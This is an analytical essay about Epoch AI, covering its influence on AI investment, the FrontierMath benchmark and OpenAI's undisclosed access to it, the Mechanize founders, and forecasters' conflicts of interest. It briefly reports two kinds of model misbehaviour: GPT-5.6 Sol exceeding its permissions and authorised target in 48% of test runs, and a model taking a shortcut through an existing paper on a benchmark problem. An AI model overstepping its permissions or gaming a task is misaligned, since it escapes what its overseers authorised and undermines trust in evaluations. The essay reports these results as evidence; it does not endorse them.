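An effect of 1% is believable, particularly if *Situational Awareness* persuaded some large investors and would have been less convincing without Epoch's numbers. An effect of 50% is very hard to believe, because OpenAI had published the trend first and growth has stayed close to its earlier rate. Extra investment also counts as part of the effect only if ChatGPT's success wouldn't have attracted it anyway.

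To show that Epoch did more harm than good, critics would have to show that its research sped up AI, that this was bad, and that better preparation didn't make up for it. The Mechanize founders reject the claim that speeding up AI is bad, and so does Sevilla now. He was less sure in October 2024, when he told Filan that on some days he thought going slowly would be better for society, and on others that society should take the risk and go faster.

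There is some evidence that Epoch's work has improved preparation for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs grants for AI policy at Coefficient Giving, says Epoch's reports often supply numbers for the timelines estimates that guide its grants. The EU's AI Office and the British government have paid Epoch for advice, and its staff have briefed members of the US Congress. Epoch chose the testimonials in its impact report, and politicians don't always learn from briefings. Still, 1% is a small improvement to expect from an organisation whose data so many people in AI policy use.

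The claim that Epoch's research did net harm therefore looks wrong, unless Epoch influenced investment much more than anyone has shown, or governments and safety researchers did almost nothing useful with what they learned. In the second case, there would be almost no benefit to weigh against the lost days, but critics would still have to show that any days were lost.

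## Did Epoch's benchmarks speed up AI?

Epoch's benchmarks have probably sped up AI very little. Most of the case against them concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI could see most of the answers, and for months Epoch told neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. That was a serious lapse, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's access helped it build better models. Anthropic, which had no such access, took the lead on the same test in June 2026.

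### How a test becomes a training tool

A benchmark can influence AI development just by giving companies something to boast about. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's FrontierMath score in its opening paragraph and quotes an Epoch researcher further down. A company that expects this kind of publicity has a reason to work on the skill the test measures.

A test helps developers more if they can run it themselves. Suppose a lab is choosing between two collections of training data for its next big model, which is too expensive to train twice. It trains a small model on each collection, and one scores 38% on a maths test while the other scores 30%. The lab now knows which collection to use. If an outside organisation keeps the questions and tests only finished models, the lab learns how well its model did but gets much less help in building a better one.

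FrontierMath was at first too hard to be much use for comparing training data. Models such as GPT-4 scored below 2% on it, according to Fortune (2025), so a small experimental model would have scored about zero whatever data it had trained on.

Developers can also train on the tasks themselves. FrontierMath shows how short that step is, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full set-up. A model receives a problem and can write and run Python programs while it works. It then submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number, and gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To turn this into an RL environment, a developer would:

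1. keep the problem, the tools and the grader as they are
2. run dozens of attempts at each problem instead of one
3. send the scores to training software instead of to a results table

The labs already have the training software, so the hard part for a supplier is finding experts to write good tasks and building graders that models can't fool. Making a benchmark involves both, so the Mechanize founders could have learned these skills through Epoch's benchmarks.

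Still, a useful test can make a poor training environment. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42%) because of errors. If an error makes the grader reject a right answer, the model loses one point on the test, but training on that problem would push the model away from correct mathematics.

Shortcuts are a problem too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one very hard problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. This is an interesting test result, but training on such problems would reward the model for looking up papers as much as for doing mathematics.

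### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who knew?

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Nat Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, paid for a pilot version. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the problems under that agreement. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

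Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't get it until shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its reasoning model o3. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper and announced the partnership, but still didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

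OpenAI's role came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong. According to the complaint, Epoch had not told the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems that OpenAI was involved, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most thought that only Epoch would use them.

Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying and what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it had not named the lab or informed them systematically.

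Epoch AI later conceded that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So OpenAI's terms explain why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why many mathematicians didn't know that any AI company was involved. Had they known, some of them might have refused to help a company build AI, or asked for more money than they would from a nonprofit.

Epoch's safeguards were also weaker than they first sounded. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who posts as bruce collected the statements from both sides. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Besiroglu mentioned a separate set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that would let Epoch check OpenAI's results. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, then said Epoch was still developing this set. Glazer believed the o3 score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

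Epoch promised to contact the mathematicians individually and to tell future contributors, before they started work, about industry funding and access to the data. It also finished the hidden set. OpenAI had meanwhile commissioned even harder problems, called Tier 4 (the original set is Tiers 1–3), and Epoch withheld more of those. The table shows what OpenAI could see before the corrections of June 2026.

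| Private problems | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Yes | Yes |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Yes | No |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 in Tier 4 | No | No |

Hiding the questions gives much better protection than hiding only the solutions, because a company with OpenAI's money can hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

### Did OpenAI gain from seeing the answers?

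Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and looked at o3's results on them only after choosing the final version of the model.

The dates support McAleese's statement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran o3 on a version of the benchmark labelled 26 November 2024, 24 days before the announcement. OpenAI might have had earlier versions, but it had little time to use them. His statement doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI had much more time to develop with access to the benchmark.

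Epoch has compared those models' scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their scores on the rest. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the first group. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
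| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI reasonably saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, but the comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage. The hidden Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would mask any benefit from seeing the others. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 hidden problems the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be anything from zero to 25 points. Comparing the scores of Anthropic's or Google's models on the two groups of problems would show whether one group is easier.

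Anthropic's results are more informative. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on FrontierMath that June, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 83% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had never seen the private problems, yet it did slightly better than OpenAI, which owned them. Any advantage OpenAI got from its access wasn't enough to keep it ahead, and Anthropic's models became very good at hard mathematics without that access. FrontierMath could still have had a broader effect if its fame led Anthropic to work harder on mathematics.

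### A benchmark that lasted less than two years

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the models Epoch had tried had together solved 57% of the problems. Epoch estimated that repeated runs of the same models would not raise that share above 70%. Eight months later, Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run, though Epoch's corrections had raised every model's score.

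GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. On 12 September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that the model had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Labs can't use a test to compare the best models once those models get nearly everything right, so any help FrontierMath gave the leading labs has mostly ended.

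Epoch already had a successor. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. (By November, GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, so two out of 68 says more about this budget and the need to write in Lean than about the limits of AI.)

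Epoch has published the problems and the code for running them, so every lab can use this benchmark as a target or for training. Epoch no longer has to trust one company with secret answers, because there are no answers to leak, but it has less control over how labs use the benchmark.

For now, a model would learn very little from training on these problems. In further attempts with bigger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved two of those five every time, which leaves only three with the mix of successes and failures that training needs. Each success on those three cost between $363 and $1,384. At $400 an attempt, 64 attempts at one problem would cost about $26,000, more than ten times what Mechanize thinks a lab spends on computing power to train on a typical task.

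### Ngo's argument about levers

Richard Ngo's criticism goes well beyond FrontierMath. In posts that thezvi collected, he wrote that the AI safety community is very good at finding "levers of power over AI", such as tests for the most worrying abilities, and that this consistently leads people to pull those levers as soon as they can. He said one group usually finds the lever and another pulls it, but with Mechanize the same people did both. He found it "particularly jarring" that they had used their work on public goods to speed up AI.

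He had warned earlier, on 17 December 2024, three days before OpenAI announced o3, that publishing tests of a dangerous ability can hasten it. The warning was about automated AI research, which many safety researchers had come to see as one of the main ways AI could get out of control. Suppose a safety group publishes 50 tasks from the daily work of AI researchers, so that everyone will know when models can do them. A lab that wants to automate its own research then has a list of useful tasks, a way to score them, and experts telling its managers that the ability matters more than almost any other. If the lab had been concentrating on chatbots, the experts' warning might change its priorities.

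Ngo thought it would be no more workable for safety people to leave AI alone than to ignore the Industrial Revolution. He instead advised them to seek the most important kinds of influence only in proportion to how well-grounded their motives are. This advice is hard to apply, since the Mechanize founders presumably think their motives are good.

His point about people fits Besiroglu well. Besiroglu was publicly answering for FrontierMath in January 2025 and three months later announced a company that would sell training tasks. His point about tests applies more directly to organisations such as METR, which test whether AI can do the work of programmers and researchers, than to Epoch, whose best-known benchmark measures mathematics rather than AI research.

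A group that only wants to warn people can also make its tests less useful to developers by keeping the tasks secret, testing only finished models, and announcing only whether a model has passed a danger level, instead of a score that labs can try to raise. But outsiders then have to trust the group's judgment, and secrecy can quickly damage that trust, as it did with FrontierMath.

### What would happen without outside tests?

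If outside groups stopped publishing benchmarks, labs would still have tests, because they already build their own. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes results from at least eight tests that OpenAI built, covering subjects such as design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry. Labs would also find AI research easier to test than almost anything else, since they employ the researchers and can record what they do. They would lose some good ideas and publicity, but everyone else would lose most of what they know about how capable AI is.

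The labs' own announcements are a poor substitute for benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture about AI's mathematical results that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that labs often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what those cost, or how much human mathematicians helped. A reader told of two solved problems can't tell whether the lab tried three or 3,000. Epoch's test of the same kind of ability has a known number of problems and a fixed budget, so its 3% is a real success rate.

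Small choices by a lab can also greatly change a score. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, and explained in a footnote that it had changed two settings. In ARC Prize's own tests, a later version of the model scored about 30 points lower on the standard set-up than on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Someone who saw only the higher figure might think AI could already master any small game without help.

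This defence works best for tests that the developer doesn't control. In December 2024, OpenAI controlled FrontierMath. It had paid for the test, owned it, and ran it on its own model, and Epoch had no hidden problems ready to check the result. Readers thought the result was independent, but they were relying on OpenAI's word.

### How strong is the evidence that tests guide labs?

Ngo said that lab researchers had called the lack of good tests a bottleneck, but he didn't quote or name any of them. McAleese called hard tests that models haven't trained on "incredibly valuable", without explaining whether he meant for improving models or for showing customers how good the models are. The Mechanize founders clearly thought that tests would help automate work, but they were about to start selling such tests.

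OpenAI's decision to pay for FrontierMath, and later for harder problems, shows that it found the test useful, but not that the test was very important to it. One outside estimate, based on the pay Epoch advertised, puts the cost of the original benchmark at between $400,000 and $2 million. That is at most about 0.01% of the $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026, and a company may pay that much for good publicity alone.

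The clearest example of rapid improvement alongside a test concerns safety. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a hard or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of this improvement came from having the test. If tests help labs improve what they measure, people who want safer AI have a reason to publish more tests of bad behaviour, even if they keep tests of dangerous abilities private.

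Comparing similar skills with and without a public benchmark would give better evidence. If models improved faster at the skill with the benchmark, and had not been improving faster before it came out, the benchmark would be a likely cause. FrontierMath can't provide this comparison on its own. Labs had a good reason to work on mathematics anyway, because software can check many of the answers. OpenAI had also built o1 before it had the FrontierMath problems.

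Refusing to make FrontierMath would probably have delayed AI as a whole by days at most. Epoch advertised for someone to lead the project on a contract of about seven months. If OpenAI had needed such a test and Epoch had refused to make it, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and made its own in roughly that time. It would have lacked one test of one skill for a few months, while it went on training models and using its other tests. The public would have had no hidden problems for checking OpenAI's results.

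## How far can a forecast be trusted when its authors have a stake in AI?

A forecaster's stake in AI is a good reason to discount their judgement, but not to doubt numbers that anyone can recheck. Nobody has shown that the Mechanize founders skewed Epoch's data or forecasts to suit a company they hoped to start. The episode did less damage to trust in that work than to the expectation that people who study AI for the public won't use what they learn to build it.

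### Is Mechanize one of a kind?

Several other people have moved between forecasting AI and making money from it. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he disputes that account. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, the essays that relied on Epoch's figures, and within months he had started a hedge fund of the same name. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025.

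Aschenbrenner's fund had reached as much as $45 billion by the summer of 2026, mostly through bets on memory-chip makers and data-centre companies. Reports of the peak differ, and this figure may include borrowed money. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When memory stocks fell by 30% in July, his banks demanded more collateral. He sold most of his public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below their market value. The fund survived with about $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic that Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated at $5 billion in November.

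The founders of Anthropic had made a similar move earlier, with far larger consequences. In 2019, while at OpenAI, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that these results helped justify training GPT-3, and that the same team led that project. They then left to start Anthropic, whose value depends on the trend continuing. The company is now preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

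Even before that, OpenAI used research measuring AI to recruit people to build it. Its 2018 study of training compute, which Dario Amodei co-wrote, ended by inviting readers to work there.

Anthropic concedes in its essay that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it never discussed the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, who all had strong reasons to speed AI up. The complaint is slightly unfair given the concession, but a single clause doesn't explain how the company corrects for any bias.

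Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned two years later and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, this put about $2 million of his equity at risk. Risking that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast dates right. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and this gives him a new interest, because a group that warns about AI will find it harder to raise money if the danger looks 30 years away.

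Dwarkesh Patel has interviewed forecasters whose company he invested in. When he talked to Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, he disclosed in his introduction that he was an investor in Mechanize. He still challenged them, arguing against their long timelines for much of the episode. Erdil had also tutored him in history for a series of episodes on twentieth-century wars, and Google, which later hired Besiroglu and Erdil, was one of the sponsors. Patel's written introduction to the November 2026 debate describes Erdil's views without mentioning the investment. Disclosing it again would have been useful, because Patel may have profited from Google's deal with Mechanize.

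Aschenbrenner and the founders of Mechanize and Anthropic all studied where AI was heading, then staked their money or careers on their conclusions. Their moves had very different effects on AI. Buying shares in a chip maker speeds up AI only slightly, by making it easier for the company to raise money, while Anthropic trains some of the most capable models. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which was already building advanced AI, so nobody could accuse them of changing sides by helping to build it, but the Mechanize founders came from a nonprofit that relied mainly on donations from people worried about AI.

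Many of these people know one another, so when several of them agree about AI, they may not have reached that opinion independently. Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross backed both Mechanize and Aschenbrenner's fund. Aschenbrenner shared an office with Patel, held happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and was engaged to Amodei's chief of staff. He also gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to try out a new benchmark.

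A handful of famous cases can't show how often forecasters go on to make money from AI. Newspapers cover forecasters who start multibillion-dollar funds, but usually not those who stay at nonprofits. Sevilla, for example, had turned down jobs at major AI labs, but he mentioned it publicly only while defending himself on a forum. Nobody has counted how many forecasters there are, either. Five who went on to make money from AI would be a quarter of a field of 20 but only 1% of a field of 500.

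### Trust in what?

Readers may trust a forecasting group to report accurate data, to judge without bias, and to show restraint in using what it learns. A group can deserve one of these kinds of trust without the others.

Suppose a town pays a geologist to look for water. She measures the wells correctly and honestly predicts that a dry-looking valley will be valuable in ten years. Then she resigns and buys the valley. Her measurements are still right and her prediction may be too, but the townspeople will probably feel that they paid for the research behind her investment. They may also hesitate to show the next geologist their maps.

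The founders' departure gives little reason to doubt Epoch's data. An author's change of job doesn't make a chip count or a list of training runs wrong, and anyone who suspects a mistake can look for it.

The founding of Mechanize gives slightly more reason to doubt its founders' judgement. But Barnett had argued against slowing AI down for more than two years before the launch, so the company can't have caused that opinion. More likely, the opinion led him to help start the company, because people who think AI is both safe and lucrative are the ones who start AI companies. Once they have started one, they have a financial reason not to change their minds, so what the founders have written since April 2025 is more suspect than what they wrote long before it.

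The episode mainly damaged trust in forecasters' restraint, which some readers need much more than others. An engineer planning power lines for 2030 needs a good estimate of how much electricity data centres will use, and can ignore what the forecasters do next. A safety researcher who shows a colleague an unpublished test of a dangerous AI ability relies on that colleague not to turn it into a product. A donor who funds forecasts in the hope of gaining time to prepare also relies on the forecasters' restraint.

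Epoch has had some internal checks on what it releases. In 2022, staff announced planned publications to their colleagues first. A reader of Epoch AI's launch post asked how often anyone had objected and what had come of it. The person who replied recalled three in-depth conversations, none of which had led to a substantive change, but offered at least three other decisions as counterexamples. This kind of check covers papers and blog posts, but not the knowledge that people take with them when they leave.

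Epoch doesn't promise that kind of restraint. Two months after the Mechanize launch, Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's mission statement that he was excited to have staff with different beliefs, and would part ways with them when working together no longer made sense. The policy is consistent, but under it, someone who shares a secret with an Epoch researcher is trusting the researcher rather than Epoch.

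### Which way would a stake push a forecast?

A financial stake in AI can bias a forecast in either direction. Some people with money in AI do exaggerate how fast it is coming, as is often assumed, because short timelines attract capital. An investor who expects AI to do a researcher's job within three years has reason to buy shares in chip makers now. But long timelines can be just as useful to people with a stake, because they make speeding up AI development look safe.

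| Who is forecasting | What they would like readers to believe |
|---|---|
| An investor who owns AI stocks | AI will earn a lot of money soon |
| A company that trains AI models | Its models will soon be very powerful, and it can keep them safe |
| A company that sells training tasks | Models still need a lot of practice, and any danger is far off |
| A group that raises money to prevent disaster | The danger is close, and donations can reduce it |

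The most convenient forecast for Mechanize would be that AI will be very useful soon and dangerous much later or never. Erdil's views in 2025 fit only the part about danger. His date of 2045 for automating remote work helps to answer critics, but it is a poor pitch to an investor who wants a return within ten years.

A stake can also reward accuracy, because an investor who gets AI wrong loses money, whereas a commentator may lose only some followers. Aschenbrenner's essays have held up fairly well in some areas. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach judged the essays' dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had predicted, for example, that power rather than chips would limit the growth of American data centres.

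Two months later Aschenbrenner's fund lost two-thirds of its value. Investors make money by being right about prices, and only if they can afford to wait. An investor who puts in $1 and borrows $3 owns $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the investor has lost 80 cents of the original dollar, and the lenders will want their money long before anyone knows what AI can do in 2030. The Decoder's headline, *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, sums this up well.

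The market also rewards what investors privately believe, which may differ from what they publish. Before buying, they gain if others stay sceptical and prices stay low. Afterwards they gain if others come round. Shortly before the crash, Aschenbrenner reported a return of 439% for the first half of the year and asked investors for fresh capital. He may have believed every word, but a fund manager who needs money has a strong reason to sound confident. (The 439% gain followed by July's loss of 67% leaves a gain of about 78%, close to the 80% he later reported for the year.)

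### How much should readers discount an interested source?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is much better at hacking than the last one, and then someone reports that it is. How much the reader should trust the report depends on how likely that source would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

In a hypothetical set of 200 claims of this kind, 100 are true. A source with no stake reports 80 of the true claims and, by mistake, 20 of the false ones. Since 80 of its 100 reports are right, a report should raise the reader's belief in a claim from 50% to 80%.

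A source that gains from being believed reports 90 of the true claims but also 60 of the false ones. Since 90 of its 150 reports are right, a report raises belief in a claim to only 60%. A source that would lose by making the claim reports only 40 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. Since 40 of its 45 reports are right, belief should rise to 89%.

| Source | Reports a true claim | Reports a false claim | Belief after a report | Belief if the source stays silent |
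|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Gains from the claim | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Loses from the claim | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. A source with a stake in the outcome can still be worth hearing, and its silence can be strong evidence. If a company would benefit from announcing a breakthrough and doesn't announce one, there probably hasn't been one.

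Some of what the Mechanize founders wrote went against their interests. Barnett's warning that wages could fall below subsistence level deserves more weight than a promise of high wages from him would. Erdil's remark that he saw no evidence that more capable AIs would turn against people suited his company, so his opinion alone isn't much evidence. He may be right, but readers should look at his arguments.

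Several sources with a stake can be convincing if they are independent. Each report from such a source multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while a report from a source with no stake multiplies them by 4 (80 ÷ 20). Three sources with a stake therefore multiply the odds by about 3.4, so it takes four to outweigh one source with no stake. If all four got the idea at the same social gathering, they may count for little more than one.

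Checking claims helps more than collecting opinions. A source that knows readers can catch false claims should make fewer of them. Suppose the source that gains from being believed still reports 90% of true claims but now only 10% of false ones. Its report then raises belief to 90%, which is higher than the table shows for the source with no stake.

### What can readers recheck in Epoch's work?

Readers can recheck much of such a forecast. Epoch AI, for example, published the assumptions behind its estimate of what OpenAI spends on computing power. For one large training run, it assumed a length of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each H100, a type of Nvidia chip. The low figures give a cost of $3,240 per chip and the high ones $11,880. Someone who finds either range implausible can substitute other numbers and see how much the answer changes.

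Readers could not fully check that estimate because it relied partly on Epoch's own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and Epoch had not yet published the method.

Epoch sometimes warns readers when it is less sure than usual. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) begins with a disclaimer that its estimates of the labs' share are "more tentative than our standard data work". The disclaimer is useful, but a range would have been more useful.

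Private benchmarks such as FrontierMath are harder to check, because outsiders can't see most of the questions. Long-range forecasts are harder still. A reader can rerun an economic model with different settings, but no dataset shows which settings are right for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Epoch also uses judgement to choose its subjects, and bias in that choice would be the hardest to notice, because outsiders can't see which reports Epoch decided not to write.

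### A test case: how good is Mythos at hacking?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Sceptics suspected hype. A company that sells AI gains when people think its models are very capable, so the announcement alone was fairly weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the claim with all the public evidence its researchers could find.

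They treated finding flaws in software and exploiting known flaws as separate skills. To measure exploitation, they combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line projected, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

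The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, software that experts had already checked very heavily, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real, but the practical gain in finding them was uncertain.

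This is mostly work that readers can recheck. An appendix explains where the scores came from, so a critic could rebuild the index, drop a benchmark or start the line at a different date. Readers have to take some details on trust. For the ExploitGym benchmark, Epoch assumed that only 65% of the tasks were possible, based on private correspondence with the benchmark's creators. Epoch added that any limit of 50% or more would give similar results, which a reader can test without seeing the correspondence.

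A bigger weakness is that many of the scores came from companies with a stake in them, so Epoch can pass on bias in the data even if it is neutral. Epoch traced much of the jump to four sets of tests, including SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic built. Mythos Preview's 100% score on SCONE-Bench comes from Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages. This supports Epoch's conclusion, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because Epoch's index already includes scores from the institute's tests.

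People can also accept the numbers and disagree about what they mean. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. He thought the real break was that companies could make models larger again. If he is right, a seven-month lead might not mean faster progress from then on.

Epoch itself had conflicting interests. OpenAI, whose model came out behind, had been a much bigger client than Anthropic. Epoch owns AI stocks, which tend to rise when AI looks powerful, but its main donor worries about dangerous AI. Anthropic had also adapted Epoch's general index of AI capabilities for its own reports, which is good for Epoch's reputation. Epoch's verdict was mixed as well, supporting half of Anthropic's claim and leaving the other half in doubt.

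But the review mentions none of them. It does warn that the organisations testing Mythos Preview weren't "totally neutral", because Anthropic had given them free credits. Epoch could easily have added a similar sentence about itself.

Epoch AI's later work is a good sign, because it included a finding that a group trying to alarm its readers could have left out. The review had warned that wide access to such abilities could lead to many more successful attacks unless people fixed flaws faster. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched another model, Claude Fable 5. This doesn't refute the warning, because a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

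### Who pays Epoch, and what do its rules leave out?

Epoch AI depends far more on one donor, Coefficient Giving, than on any AI company. About 98% of the $26.7 million in large donations that Epoch lists for 2026 came from Coefficient Giving. That gives Epoch a reason to study whatever worries its donor, though Coefficient Giving's renewed support suggests that the donor doesn't insist on agreement.

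Epoch has also worked for four companies whose models it compares.

| Company | Work that Epoch lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25), an audit of its data and a checker for a set of unsolved problems (both 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25), model evaluations (2025) and a test of its AI mathematician (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a benchmark (2024) |

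Epoch doesn't publish the value of these contracts, and it may leave out any worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from the industry it measures, or whether losing one of these clients would hurt it financially.

Epoch invests some of its own money in chip and AI stocks. It expects them to gain most in the scenarios where its work matters most, which would give it more to spend when it needed it. That makes sense as a hedge, but Epoch gives neither the amount nor the names of the companies. The direct temptation is probably tiny. If Epoch owned $10 million of these stocks and one of its reports raised their price by 0.1%, it would gain $10,000, far less than a grant of $22.7 million. Any effect would more likely be gradual, with Epoch's staff becoming slightly more receptive to good news about AI.

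Epoch's published rules are mainly about its clients. It asks questions before accepting one, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise companies. In 2025 it was considering testing models for labs before release, but it worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. An older version of Epoch's funding information included a short conflict-of-interest statement acknowledging its contracts and investments.

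None of these rules limits which stocks employees may own or requires anyone to stay off a project because of a financial interest. Epoch may have private rules about this, but readers can't rely on them without seeing them.

Apollo Research, which the former Epoch researcher Marius Hobbhahn founded, has more specific rules. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Apollo also refuses payment that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it tests.

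Journalists have similar rules. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, gives the example of a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company. The reporter may not cover that company directly and must disclose the relationship when writing about its competitors. The rules don't cover friendships, which leaves out many relationships in a field where forecasters, investors and lab employees share offices and social circles.

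Epoch could easily adopt Apollo's rule. Under it, an employee who owned a lot of Anthropic stock would have had no part in the Mythos review. But the rule would not have stopped anyone from founding Mechanize, because it protects a group's judgement and does not restrict what people do with their knowledge after they resign. Restricting that would require an agreement with staff, which is much harder to write and enforce.

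### What should readers ask a forecasting group?

A few questions will usually show how much a stake matters.

1. Can someone outside the group redo the calculation from public data? If so, the authors' motives matter much less, especially if a person with the opposite interest has tried it and got the same answer.
2. Which answer would have made the authors richer or pleased their main donor? If they gave a different one, it deserves extra weight.
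3. Where did the underlying numbers come from? A neutral group may be repeating figures from a company that wants to impress its customers.
4. Has the group published dull results, and results that embarrassed its clients? One that only ever finds exciting things is probably choosing what to release.
5. What may its staff own, and what may they do with unpublished work, including after they leave? Someone who only wants to know how many chips Google has can skip this question, but a donor should ask it before giving money, and a researcher before sharing a secret.
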